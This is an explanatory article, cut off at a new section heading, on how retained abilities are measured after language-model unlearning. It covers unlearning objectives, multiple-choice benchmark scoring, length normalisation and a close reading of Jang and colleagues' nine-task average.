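# Measuring what a language model keeps after unlearning: average zero-shot accuracy on common-sense benchmarks

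## Unlearning, the benchmarks, and how a zero-shot score is computed

Unlearning means changing a trained language model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or knowledge. Privacy law may require a company to remove a person's records from a model it has already trained, or a developer may want a model that can no longer help anyone make a biological weapon. In both cases the model should keep its other knowledge and abilities. Researchers commonly check this by running several multiple-choice benchmarks before and after unlearning and comparing the average share of correct answers. This measure is called average zero-shot accuracy on common-sense benchmarks, "zero-shot" because the prompts contain no worked examples and "common-sense" because many of the benchmarks test everyday reasoning.

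### What should survive, and compared with what

Researchers usually start from two bodies of text. The forget set is the data or knowledge they want to remove, and the retain set is data they use during unlearning to hold the rest of the model's behaviour in place. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write the job as one minimisation over the model's parameters $\theta$:

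$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

The first term gets smaller as the model unlearns the forget set $D_f$. The second gets bigger as its behaviour on the retain set $D_r$ deteriorates, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of that deterioration. Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models*, instead keep the model's other abilities as high as possible, subject to a minimum amount of forgetting. When methods are compared under the weighted sum, one can look harmless simply because it forgot very little, and a fixed minimum prevents this.

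Retained utility is how well the unlearned model still performs on everything it was not meant to forget. Performance on the retain set is a poor measure of this, because the retain set was used in training. Fan and colleagues, for example, used biosecurity text as the forget set and general Wikipedia text as the retain set. A model could still predict Wikipedia articles well but get worse at something else, so researchers use tests that were not part of the training.

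The ideal comparison would be a model trained from scratch on everything except the forget set. Feng and colleagues call such retraining the gold standard in earlier work on classification models. The retrained model would show how much accuracy loss to expect. A model that never saw virology texts will do worse on some medical questions, and that shouldn't count as damage. But in their survey *Unlearning in LLMs*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) judge full retraining prohibitively expensive for models with billions or trillions of parameters. Some older schemes split the training data into shards so that a deletion request means retraining only one piece, but developers must set this up before training.

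So the reference is the original model, before unlearning. It is a weaker reference than a retrained model because every drop in score looks like damage, including drops that retraining would also have caused. This probably matters little when the forget set is narrow and the benchmark tests everyday reasoning. For example, leaving one series of novels out of the training data should hardly affect a model's answers about how to clean a gutter.

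The comparison also depends on which model counts as the original. Two well-known unlearning test suites, TOFU and MUSE, first fine-tune a model on the text that it will later have to forget. Fan and colleagues found that this fine-tuning substantially reduced the model's ability to follow instructions, before any unlearning. A comparison that treats the fine-tuned model as the original leaves out that drop.

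### Three unlearning methods

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to make the training text more probable. Gradient ascent adjusts them to make the text in the forget set less probable. This objective has no natural stopping point, and Lizzo and Heck describe the method as unstable at scale and prone to damaging unrelated abilities. A common variant, gradient difference, adds ordinary training on the retain set.

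Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats forget-set text as a dispreferred answer. Its loss, as Fan and colleagues give it, is

$$\ell_{\text{NPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model now gives to text $y$ after prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the original model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Differentiating the loss shows why it is gentler than gradient ascent. Each passage pushes on the model with weight $2\sigma(\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}))$, which starts at 1, exactly as in gradient ascent, and shrinks towards zero as the passage becomes less probable than it used to be. With $\beta = 0.1$, a passage whose log-probability has fallen by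 20 pushes with about a quarter of its initial force. Lizzo and Heck report that this slows the collapse considerably. They do not say that it prevents it.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. It minimises $\lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,u\rVert^2$ on forget-set text, where $M_\theta(x)$ denotes the activations at a chosen layer, $u$ is a random vector and $c$ sets its size. After training, forget-set text produces activations close to noise at that layer, so the later layers receive little usable information.

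### The benchmarks

The usual tool for the before-and-after test is the Language Model Evaluation Harness, an open-source program from the research group EleutherAI that runs a large collection of benchmarks on any language model. Its developers explain why multiple choice is useful in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). A correct answer can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic way to tell whether two wordings mean the same thing is to use a language model, which is the kind of system being tested. With a fixed list of options, a program can check the answer mechanically.

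Unlearning papers commonly use six benchmarks and often add two smaller ones. The question counts in this table come from a copy of the Harness's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

| Benchmark | Source of the questions | Options | Questions | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Google queries with Wikipedia passages | 2 | 3,270 | 50% by guessing, about 62% by always answering yes |
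| HellaSwag | Video captions and WikiHow articles | 4 | 10,042 | 25% |
| WinoGrande | Sentences by crowd workers | 2 | 1,267 | 50% |
| ARC-Easy | School science exams | 3 to 5, usually 4 | 2,376 | about 25% |
| ARC-Challenge | School science exams, harder part | 3 to 5, usually 4 | 1,172 | about 25% |
| PIQA | Everyday tasks by crowd workers | 2 | 1,838 | 50% |
| OpenBookQA | Questions built on elementary science facts | 4 | 500 | 25% |
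| RTE | Pairs of short texts | 2 | 277 | about 50% |

BoolQ is a set of yes/no questions that people typed into Google. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) kept queries that began with words such as "did" or "is" and returned a Wikipedia page in the first five results. An annotator then found a passage on that page that answered the question and marked the answer. In an invented example, the passage is about the lighthouse at Harrow Point, which was automated in 1974 and whose last keeper left that year. The question is "does harrow point lighthouse have a keeper", and the answer is no.

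Most BoolQ answers are yes. The share is 62.31% in the training questions, and Clark and colleagues report 62% accuracy for a program that always picks the more common answer. The realistic baseline for BoolQ is therefore 62%, well above the 50% of a coin toss. In EleutherAI's *tuning on eval harness*, a model with 2.7 billion parameters scored 63.0% zero-shot. Nobody could tell from that score alone whether the model had used the passages at all.

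HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the correct ending for a short description. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, took the openings from captions of activity videos and from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles. In an invented example, the opening might be "A man leans a ladder against the gutter and climbs up with a bucket. He…", with the true ending "scoops out wet leaves and drops them in" and a false ending "pours the ladder into the bucket". The real false endings are more plausible. A language model wrote many of them, and a classifier was trained to tell them from the human endings. Zellers and colleagues replaced the false endings the classifier caught with ones it missed, then repeated the process with a new classifier. Human raters removed false endings that seemed realistic. People got 95.6% of the questions right, while BERT-Large, the best model tested,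 got 47.3%. The filtering also left faults in the questions, which a later audit set out to count.

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) built *WinoGrande* by paying crowd workers to write pairs of nearly identical sentences in which a small change of wording reverses the answer. The blank in "Priya lent Hannah an umbrella because _ had a spare one" stands for Priya, but it would stand for Hannah if the sentence ended with "had none". Three other workers checked each question, and about 53,000 of 77,000 passed. An algorithm then discarded questions whose answers simple classifiers could predict from a numerical summary of the text, which left 12,282. People score 94%. The team never published the test answers, so researchers use the 1,267 development questions, as the Harness does.

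ARC consists of questions from American school exams for grades 3 to 9. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, collected 7,787 of them and put a question in the Challenge part only if two simple programs both failed on it. One program searched a web corpus for a sentence stating the answer, and the other measured how often words from the question and the option occur together. The remaining questions became ARC-Easy. "Which part of a plant takes in most of its water?", with roots, petals, seeds and fruit as options, would probably be in the Easy part, since many web pages state the answer outright. "A puddle vanishes on a sunny afternoon. Where did most of the water go?" is more likely to be a Challenge question.

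Each PIQA question gives a practical goal and two possible solutions, one of them wrong. For example, it might ask whether to stop a chopping board sliding about by putting a damp cloth or a sheet of baking paper under it. Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2019) asked crowd workers to write a goal, a solution and a subtly wrong "trick", and showed them projects from the how-to site Instructables to draw them away from the obvious uses of forks and hammers. In roughly 60% of the questions, the two solutions differ by only a word or two. People answer about 95% of the questions correctly.

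OpenBookQA, introduced in *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues, 2018), has about 6,000 questions built around 1,326 elementary science facts. Each question combines a fact with ordinary knowledge. For example, a question based on "friction produces heat" might ask what would warm a hiker's hands, with "rubbing them together" as one of four options. Each question in RTE (recognizing textual entailment) gives two texts and asks whether the second follows from the first. If the first reports that high wind stopped Monday's ferry and the second that the ferry sailed on Monday, the answer is no.

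"Common-sense" is a loose label for this collection. It fits HellaSwag, WinoGrande and PIQA, which were designed to test common sense, but ARC tests school science, and BoolQ tests reading comprehension, since the passage in the prompt contains the information needed to answer. Because ARC includes questions on heredity and the circulatory system, a method that removes biological knowledge could lower an ARC score by removing slightly more than intended. The same forget set would have no obvious way to affect performance on a WinoGrande sentence about umbrellas.

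### From probabilities to an answer

In all these benchmarks, the Harness gets an answer out of a model without having it write anything. The procedure is option scoring, and Biderman and colleagues set it out in detail. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position a model gives a probability to every token that could come next. For one question, the program does the following:

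1. It joins the question to the first option and runs the model over the combined text once.
2. For each token of the option, it looks up the probability that the model gave that token, given the question and the option's earlier tokens, and takes the logarithm.
3. It adds up these logarithms. The sum is the log-probability of the whole option.
4. It does the same for the other options and takes the one with the highest sum as the model's answer.

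In symbols, for a question $x$ and an option $y$ made of tokens $y_0, \ldots, y_{m-1}$,

$$\log P(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}\log p(y_i\mid x, y_0,\ldots,y_{i-1})$$

Logarithms of probabilities are zero or negative, so the highest sum is the one nearest zero. Accuracy on a benchmark is the share of questions on which the option with the highest sum is correct. Scoring takes little compute. A HellaSwag question takes four passes through the model, and a BoolQ question can take one if "yes" and "no" are single tokens, because the same pass yields both probabilities. The six main benchmarks together have just under 20,000 questions. Scoring requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services withhold, but a researcher who has altered a model's parameters already has that access.

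Accuracy depends only on how the options rank, so it changes only when one option overtakes another. If unlearning lowers the log-probability of every option by 5, each option becomes about 150 times less probable, but accuracy stays the same. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026), a study of how to set up tests for language models, pairs accuracy with two measures computed from the probabilities themselves. These measures move gradually and can detect changes that don't affect the ranking. The paper studies models early in training, but the same difficulty arises with a model that is slowly getting worse.

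### Long options and short ones

Adding logarithms puts long options at a disadvantage, because every extra token makes the sum more negative. The standard remedy is to divide each sum by the option's length before comparing. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* gives the formulas for both scores. The Harness labels the plain version "acc" and the length-normalised version "acc_norm". It measures length in bytes, which for ordinary English text is the same as counting characters.

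In an invented example, a model must answer the question "Why do builders put foam inside walls?" It gives a log-probability of −9 to the option "Foam is light yellow", which has 20 characters, and −15 to the option "Foam traps air, and trapped air passes heat only very slowly", which has 60.

| Option | Characters | Log-probability | Per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foam is light yellow | 20 | −9 | −0.45 |
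| Foam traps air, and trapped air passes heat only very slowly | 60 | −15 | −0.25 |

The short option has the higher total log-probability, −9 against −15, so as a complete string it is about 400 times as probable as the long one. The long option has the higher log-probability per character, −0.25 against −0.45. The model therefore gets the question wrong under one scoring rule and right under the other, even though its probabilities are the same.

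Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that the normalised score can also be biased, because dividing by length often over-corrects and favours long answers. Oostermeijer proposes a third rule, which computes each option's probability from an explicit assumption about how long answers tend to be. This rule showed less length bias than the other two across the benchmarks tested. An older alternative subtracts the log-probability the option would have without the question, so that a phrase gets no credit for being common in general.

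How much the choice matters depends on the benchmark. PIQA's paired solutions are nearly equal in length, but ARC-Challenge's options range from one word to 39, and there the two rules can pick different answers. For EleutherAI's 2.7-billion-parameter model, normalisation lowered the ARC-Easy score from 61.1% to 53.9% but raised the ARC-Challenge score from 27.5% to 30.1%.

EleutherAI then fine-tuned that model on the training portions of various benchmarks and tested it again. On ARC-Easy, the plain score fell from 61.1% to 56.0%, while the normalised score rose from 53.9% to 55.8%. The rise is small enough that chance in the selection of questions might account for it, but the fall is too large for that, and a reader who saw only the normalised score would not know about it. Unlearning is different from fine-tuning, but it also changes a model's parameters, so the two scores could also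 move in opposite directions in a comparison before and after unlearning.

The Harness's documentation lists both scores for HellaSwag, PIQA, OpenBookQA and the two parts of ARC, and only the plain score for BoolQ, WinoGrande and RTE. An "average zero-shot accuracy" can therefore mix the two scores. Unless a paper specifies which score it used for each benchmark, its average is hard to compare with those in other papers.

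### Letters instead of words

The examples so far score the words of each option. An alternative is to list the options in the prompt as A, B, C and D and score only the letters. This removes the length problem because all the options then have the same length, but the model has to connect each letter with its text, and not every model can. Biderman and colleagues tried both formats on ARC-Easy with GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model from 2022. It scored 72.4% when they scored the words and 26.5%, roughly what guessing would give, when they scored the letters. Mistral-7B, a more recent model, did better with letters on ARC-Challenge, scoring 72.4% compared with 50.1% with words.

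Neither figure is the true one. The tests before and after unlearning must use the same format. A drop in the letter format could mean that the model has lost the ability to answer by letter but kept the knowledge, and nobody can tell from the score alone whether it has lost that ability or the knowledge itself.

### How WinoGrande works

WinoGrande needs its own procedure because the blank is in the middle of the sentence. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that the Harness uses. The program fills the blank with each name in turn and scores only the words after it. For the umbrella sentence, it compares the log-probability of "had a spare one" following "Priya lent Hannah an umbrella because Priya" with its log-probability following "Priya lent Hannah an umbrella because Hannah". It picks the name that makes the rest of the sentence more probable.

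The program never scores the name itself, so a name that is common in the training data gets no direct advantage. The scored words are also identical in both cases, so there is no need to correct for length. But as Gevers and colleagues point out, the score reflects how natural the continuation sounds, which is only indirect evidence about whom the model would put in the blank.

To test how much the results depended on this, they rewrote the WinoGrande questions so that the blank came last and the program could score the names directly. They also removed 82 questions that broke the benchmark's rules. Every model they tried did worse. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, fell from 69% to 58% in its 7-billion-parameter version and from 78% to 70% in its largest. Guessing would score 50%, so the smaller model's margin over chance shrank from 19 points to 8. Part of the drop may come from the rewriting,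 which can make a sentence clumsier, but a WinoGrande score clearly depends on how the question is written, so an unlearned model that keeps its score has kept its performance on one form of the question.

### The task average

With an accuracy for each benchmark, the last step is short. If a study uses $K$ benchmarks, and the model answers $c_k$ of the $N_k$ questions in benchmark $k$ correctly, the task average is

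$$\bar{A}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}A_k,\qquad A_k=\frac{c_k}{N_k}$$

Every benchmark gets the same weight. RTE has 277 questions and HellaSwag has 10,042, so one RTE answer moves the average as much as about 36 HellaSwag answers. The average changes by the mean of the changes on the individual benchmarks. If a model loses 6 points on HellaSwag and nothing on five other benchmarks, its average falls by 1 point. If it also gains 6 points on PIQA, one of those five, the average does not change.

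Several unlearning studies report MMLU beside the common-sense benchmarks or in place of them. MMLU is an exam-style benchmark with four options per question and 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Its official score is the share of all questions answered correctly, so the 1,534 law questions count for far more than the 100 on abstract algebra. Biderman and colleagues note that averaging over the subjects instead shifts the result by several points. A study that includes the official score as a single entry in a task average therefore mixes two ways of weighting, by question within MMLU and by task across the benchmarks.

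The task average also has a floor well above zero. A model that guessed on every question would average about 37.5% over the six main benchmarks, and one that guessed on five and always answered yes on BoolQ would average about 39.5%. A model with an average of 65% is about 25 points above that second floor, so a fall to 60% removes about a fifth of the margin. The floor also differs between benchmarks, so equal scores can be different distances above chance. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), a study of whether models can tell that they are running at reduced numerical precision, had the same problem with two- and three-option questions and corrected each accuracy for chance before averaging. The usual correction is $(A-q)/(1-q)$, where $A$ is the accuracy and $q$ is the chance level. It turns 60% into 20% on a two-option benchmark such as PIQA and into 47% on a four-option one such as HellaSwag.

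## The first nine-task average: Jang and colleagues, 2022

Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) introduced the task average to language-model unlearning in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*. They wanted to honour a person's legal right to the deletion of their data without the computation of full retraining. Their method was gradient ascent on the text to be forgotten. They estimated that it would take about a thousandth of a day on one high-end graphics processor, compared with about 900 days to retrain a model without the data. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, still counts methods of this family as the most widely used. Jang and colleagues argued that stronger privacy may mean little if the model loses its original abilities, so they scored each model on nine tasks before and after unlearning and compared the averages.

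### Forgetting 32 passages at once

Jang and colleagues used three sizes of GPT-Neo, with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of text. The forget set came from a public challenge that lists 15,000 Pile passages, each 200 tokens long, which models reproduce easily. Many are boilerplate, such as software licences, a publisher's office addresses, or the recipients of an email at the energy company Enron. Jang and colleagues drew 32 passages at random and trained each model to forget them all at once. They did this with five random draws and reported the mean.

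Jang and colleagues used two measures to decide when to stop unlearning. For extraction likelihood, they cut a passage at every possible point, had the model continue from each, and calculated the share of ten-token strings in the model's text that also occurred in the real remainder. Memorisation accuracy is the share of positions at which the model's most probable next token is the true one. A passage counted as forgotten when both measures were no higher than the model's average on 10,000 passages it had never seen. For the 1.3B model, those limits were 5.7% for extraction likelihood and 33.3% for memorisation accuracy. After about 14 rounds of training on the 32 passages, extraction likelihood had fallen from 67.6% to 1.9% and memorisation accuracy from 92.2% to 30.4%.

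Jang and colleagues also recorded results at a less strict stopping point, when the passages had become harder to extract from the model than from OPT, a family of models of the same sizes trained on text with fewer duplicates.

The 2022 text and the version published in 2023 give different formulas for the training objective. The 2022 text minimises $-\sum_t \log(1-p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t}))$, which levels off as the passage becomes improbable. The 2023 version uses plain gradient ascent, which does not level off. Both report the same results and describe the method as reversing the direction of ordinary training.

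### The nine tasks and the dialogue tests

Five of the nine tasks were HellaSwag, WinoGrande, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and PIQA. The other four were:

- LAMBADA, in which the model must predict the last word of a passage, and the last sentence alone is not enough to guess it. In an invented example, a boy spends a week making a kite for his sister, and the passage ends "On Sunday she tore off the wrapping and hugged her new…".
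- COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event from two options.
- MathQA, which consists of mathematical word problems with five options.
- PubMedQA, which asks questions about biomedical research, to be answered yes, no or maybe.

Unlike the other benchmarks, LAMBADA has no list of options. The model has to rank the right word above every other word in its vocabulary, so a damaged model can score close to zero.

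Jang and colleagues also used four collections of conversations, in which the model writes the next reply. Each reply is scored by F1, which measures its word overlap with the reply a person gave. If $P$ is the fraction of the model's words that appear in the human reply and $R$ is the fraction of the human's words that appear in the model's, then $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$. Because a remark can have many good replies, even an intact model scores low. The original GPT-Neo models averaged between 9.4 and 11.5 out of 100.

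### Why they preferred accuracy to perplexity

A more traditional way to check a language model is to measure how well it predicts ordinary text. Perplexity does this:

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right)$$

where $x_1,\ldots,x_T$ are the tokens of the text. A perplexity of 11 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

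Perplexity rose after unlearning in all three models, but Jang and colleagues argue in an appendix that the increase overstates the damage. They suggest that gradient ascent spreads the model's probabilities more evenly over the vocabulary, which is bound to raise perplexity. Because the benchmark scores hardly changed, they infer that the model's top choice usually stayed the same.

Suppose the right next token has a probability of 0.5 and the next most likely token has 0.3. After unlearning, their probabilities fall to 0.2 and 0.1, with the rest spread thinly over thousands of other tokens. The perplexity on the right token has risen from 2 to 5, but it still ranks first, so a test based only on the ranking would show no change.

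The argument explains how perplexity can rise while accuracy stays the same, but it doesn't show that the rise is harmless. Most of the nine tasks compare only two to five options, so they barely test whether the right token still ranks first in the whole vocabulary. Softening also matters when a model writes by sampling tokens from its probabilities, because it then picks poor tokens more often. In the 2023 version, Jang and colleagues compared their method with one that leaves the parameters alone and only softens the model's probabilities, by mixing in a uniform distribution as it writes. The 1.3B model's dialogue score was 7.1 with this method, against 11.5 for the unmodified model. They could not compute a nine-task average for it because the method acts only when the model writes.

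Their own results give some support to their caution about perplexity. Perplexity on Pile text rose by 38% for the 1.3B model and 72% for the 2.7B model, but dialogue performance fell far more for the 1.3B model.

### The practical case for the average

Perplexity also takes little compute, so the choice between it and a task average depends on the argument above. But a task average has several practical advantages over reading what the model writes.

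A study like this has to check many models. Jang and colleagues' tables of individual runs cover 75 altered models from the main experiments and 40 more from a comparison of text types. A program can score all of them on the nine tasks without a person supervising it or judging the answers, and anyone with the same model and scoring rules can repeat the measurement. In *Learn while Unlearn*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead hired people to rate the models' text and had GPT-4 rate it too. The two sets of ratings agreed well, with a correlation of 0.89, but such ratings cost money for every reply, and a different judge may rate the same reply differently.

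The average also works on models that cannot follow instructions. GPT-Neo learned only to continue text, so it may well follow a question with another question, leaving a judge no answer to grade. Option scoring avoids this problem because it needs only the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options.

The questions also have little to do with the forget set, except perhaps PubMedQA when the forgotten text is biomedical, so a drop in the score is very probably unintended damage.

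Other researchers adopted the design. Tang and colleagues used the same nine tasks and four dialogue collections, and *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own* (2024) also reports an average over nine tasks and results on four dialogue sets. But many later papers average over different tasks.

### A steady average and worse replies

The table gives the results for the stricter criterion, with 32 passages forgotten at once.

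| Model | Nine-task average | Dialogue F1 | Perplexity on the Pile | Perplexity on Wikitext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 43.4 → 39.9 | 9.4 → 2.6 | 17.8 → 577.6 | 38.3 → 1,986.1 |
| 1.3B | 49.8 → 49.7 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 11.5 → 15.8 | 18.6 → 26.8 |
| 2.7B | 52.3 → 51.9 | 11.5 → 11.1 | 10.4 → 17.9 | 16.2 → 21.1 |

The largest model did well on both kinds of test after unlearning. For the 1.3B model, the average fell by 0.1 points, while the dialogue score fell by about a quarter. At the laxer stopping point, the average was already 49.7 and the dialogue score was 11.6, slightly above the original. Continuing to the stricter criterion lowered the dialogue score by 3.1 points but left the average at 49.7.

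Both scores fell in the 125M model, but the average was a poor measure of how far the model had deteriorated. In one of the five runs, the average was 42.0, only 1.4 points below the original model's, while the dialogue score fell from 9.4 to 1.5. In another, the average was 38.0 and the dialogue score was 0.0, so the replies shared almost no words with the human ones.

F1 is a crude measure because a sensible reply in different words can score badly. The 2.7B model's five runs ranged from 8.9 to 13.0, so its drop of 0.4 points means little. The 1.3B model's drop of 3 points is less doubtful but still uncertain. Differences in wording are much less likely to explain scores near zero. *UNDIAL* (2024) found a similar contrast on GPT-Neo 125M, where question-answering scores stayed within 5% of the original but measures of written text were much more sensitive. A wider comparison of methods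 in 2026 directly examined the gap between choosing answers and writing them.

The dialogue results changed how Jang and colleagues described their findings. In 2022 they put these results in an appendix, and the abstract reported little or no degradation and sometimes a substantial improvement. In the 2023 version, they report the dialogue average beside the nine-task average in the main results and call the 1.3B model's loss on dialogue severe. The 2023 abstract limits the claim of little or no degradation to larger models and no longer mentions improvement.

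### The gains on LAMBADA

The improvement came mostly from LAMBADA. Jang and colleagues highlight gains of 8.0 points for the 125M model (37.6% to 45.6%), 10.1 for the 1.3B model (57.4% to 67.5%) and 7.9 for the 2.7B model (62.2% to 70.1%).

Each of these is the best of 25 runs at that size, and in other runs the score fell. The 125M model's LAMBADA score after forgetting 32 passages ranged from 2.6% to 45.6%, depending on which passages it forgot, with a mean of 30.4%, well below the original score. For the two larger models, the mean rose by 4.7 and 2.3 points.

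The gain on LAMBADA is repeatable, at least for this method. *Protecting Privacy Through Approximating Optimal Parameters for Sequence Unlearning in Language Models* (2024) reran the method on GPT-Neo, and the LAMBADA score rose from 57.2% to 67.1% while all four dialogue scores fell. Jang's individual runs show the same combination. At both 1.3B and 2.7B, of the five runs that forgot 32 passages, the one with the highest LAMBADA score had the lowest dialogue score (5.8 at 1.3B and 8.9 at 2.7B). So the gain probably doesn't mean that the model is better. It might come from a change in which words the model favours that happens to suit the test. Jang and colleagues compare the gain to earlier work in which forgetting followed by relearning improved image classifiers, but their models did no relearning, and the cause remains unknown.

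Whatever its cause, the gain on LAMBADA raises the average. When the 1.3B model forgot 32 passages, LAMBADA rose by 4.7 points, while ARC-Easy fell by 2.9, PIQA by 1.0 and PubMedQA by 1.0. The mean of the eight tasks other than LAMBADA fell by 0.6 points, which is still small but several times the reported nine-task drop of 0.1.

Averaging over runs also hides differences between them. The 49.7 is the mean of five runs that scored 50.0, 47.6, 50.6, 49.8 and 50.5. The run that scored 47.6 looks like the most damaged, mainly because PubMedQA fell to 39.4%, but its dialogue score of 10.8 was the highest of the five. Choosing the model with the best average would have meant rejecting the one that did best on dialogue. Five runs are too few to suggest a general rule, and the 2.7B runs don't show this pattern.

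### When the average does fall

The nine-task average does fall when unlearning causes broad damage. Jang and colleagues also had the models forget 128 passages at once, and every model got clearly worse. Their individual runs give mean scores of 35.9 for the 125M model, 44.1 for the 1.3B model and 44.4 for the 2.7B model, drops of 7.5, 5.7 and 7.9 points. Accuracy fell on several tasks. In the 1.3B model, HellaSwag accuracy fell from 37.0% to between 27.6% and 31.1%, and PIQA accuracy fell from 70.4% to between 57.7% and 66.1%.

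They then split the same 128 passages into four batches of 32 and had the model forget one batch after another. This time the average hardly fell. Earlier batches stayed forgotten, and later ones took only one or two rounds of training, perhaps because the passages resemble one another. Judged by the average, forgetting in batches looks much safer, but it may still have harmed the model's dialogue. They report dialogue scores only for forgetting 32 passages at once, and in that test the 1.3B model lost a quarter of its dialogue score while its average held steady.

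A model that guessed on the eight tasks with fixed options and got nothing right on LAMBADA would average about 31%, but the practical floor is probably higher because of PubMedQA. The 125M model scored exactly 57.6% on PubMedQA before unlearning and again in 14 of the 25 runs. Altered models would be unlikely to match so exactly unless they gave the same answer to every question. If a constant answer scores 57.6%, the floor for the nine-task average is 33.6%.

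Tang and colleagues inadvertently tested this estimate. They reran Jang's method on 128 passages, but in small batches, which Jang and colleagues had warned against, and the models collapsed. In a published sample, the model outputs "the" ten times in a row when given a passage about cloud computing. Perplexity on Wikitext exceeded 10,000 at every model size. The nine-task averages were 35.1, 34.0 and 34.0.

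A fall to 34 is therefore a total loss, and smaller falls should be measured against the distance to that floor. The 125M model in Jang's main experiment started 9.8 points above the floor and lost 3.5 of them, more than a third. One of the 2.7B model's runs with 128 passages ended at 34.8, with LAMBADA at 0.4%. The model had essentially collapsed, though its average was still two thirds of the original 52.3.

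Gradient ascent has since become known for this kind of collapse, which *Opt-Out* (2024) describes as catastrophic. The extent of the damage depends heavily on the settings. Jang and colleagues found that a higher learning rate made the model forget faster but damaged it substantially, while a lower one preserved its scores but did not make it forget enough within ten rounds. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) reports that higher learning rates or longer training worsened both reasoning and dialogue, in experiments that trained only a small set of added parameters. In these cases the damage is broad enough to show up in a task average.

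### Damage in a few tasks

To see why some text is harder to forget, Jang and colleagues sorted the passages by source. They trained the 1.3B model for ten rounds to forget eight passages at a time from one source, and again averaged the results over five draws. Unlearning Enron emails lowered the nine-task average by 0.4 points, while unlearning the background sections of US patents lowered it by 4.5. Unlearning highly patterned text, such as code and lists of addresses, generally lowered the average less than unlearning ordinary prose.

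The number of rounds was fixed, so the model did not forget every source equally well. After ten rounds on court opinions, extraction likelihood was still 12.1%, about twice the limit for forgetting. The 1.1-point drop for that source might have been larger if training had continued.

The full results for two of the sources show which tasks lost accuracy. PubMed Central is an archive of biomedical articles. The last row is the mean for only the five tasks common in later unlearning papers.

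| Task | Before | After forgetting PubMed Central text | After forgetting patent text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 37.0 | 36.5 | 33.7 |
| LAMBADA | 57.4 | 44.5 | 44.7 |
| WinoGrande | 54.9 | 54.1 | 53.5 |
| COPA | 70.0 | 69.6 | 67.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 56.6 | 55.6 | 45.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25.8 | 24.8 | 24.0 |
| PIQA | 70.4 | 70.0 | 67.0 |
| MathQA | 21.9 | 21.9 | 21.5 |
| PubMedQA | 53.8 | 46.4 | 50.3 |
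| Nine-task average | 49.8 | 47.0 | 45.3 |
| Mean of HellaSwag, WinoGrande, both ARC parts and PIQA | 48.9 | 48.2 | 44.8 |

After the model unlearned PubMed Central text, the nine-task average fell by 2.8 points. LAMBADA lost 12.9 points and PubMedQA lost 7.4, together more than four fifths of the total loss. No other task lost more than 1 point. The average would have fallen by the same amount if every task had lost 2.8 points, so it can't distinguish damage to a few tasks from damage to all of them.

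The five-task mean fell by only 0.7 points. A researcher who ran only those five tasks would probably have concluded that the model was nearly intact. That was true for the five tasks, but the two large losses were on other tests.

The fall on PubMedQA after the model forgot text from a medical archive is doubtful evidence that it lost medical knowledge. The score fell almost as far, to 47.4%, after the model forgot passages from books. The example that Jang and colleagues print from PubMed Central is a journal's standard acceptance letter, which contains no medicine. PubMedQA also has only three possible answers, so a general shift towards "no" or "maybe" could have lowered the score without any loss of knowledge.

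Patent text had a different effect. Accuracy fell on all nine tasks, and on ARC-Easy it fell from 56.6% to 45.9%. Because ARC-Easy is one of the five common tasks, the five-task mean reflected this damage. It fell by 4.1 points, over half of which came from ARC-Easy, while the nine-task mean fell by 4.5.

The individual runs suggest that the drop on ARC-Easy came from a broad decline in two of the five models rather than a specific loss of school science. With those two draws, ARC-Easy fell to 39.0% and 36.9%, HellaSwag to about 31% and PIQA to about 64%, and the models were worse at nearly everything. The other three had much milder losses and stayed above 50% on ARC-Easy, so the mean of 45.9% is not close to any of the five scores.

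## Forgetting Harry Potter: seven benchmarks reported one by one, 2023

Jang and colleagues' main experiment removed about 6,400 tokens of text at a time. A year later, Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, set out to remove all the Harry Potter novels, about 2.1 million tokens. They used Llama-2-7B-chat, a version of Llama 2 that Meta had trained to hold conversations. They tested the model's general abilities on BoolQ, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, PIQA, OpenBookQA and both parts of ARC, and called its performance "almost unaffected". They reported all seven scores at six points during the unlearning, without an average, so readers can see when each score changed.

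### Training on generic predictions

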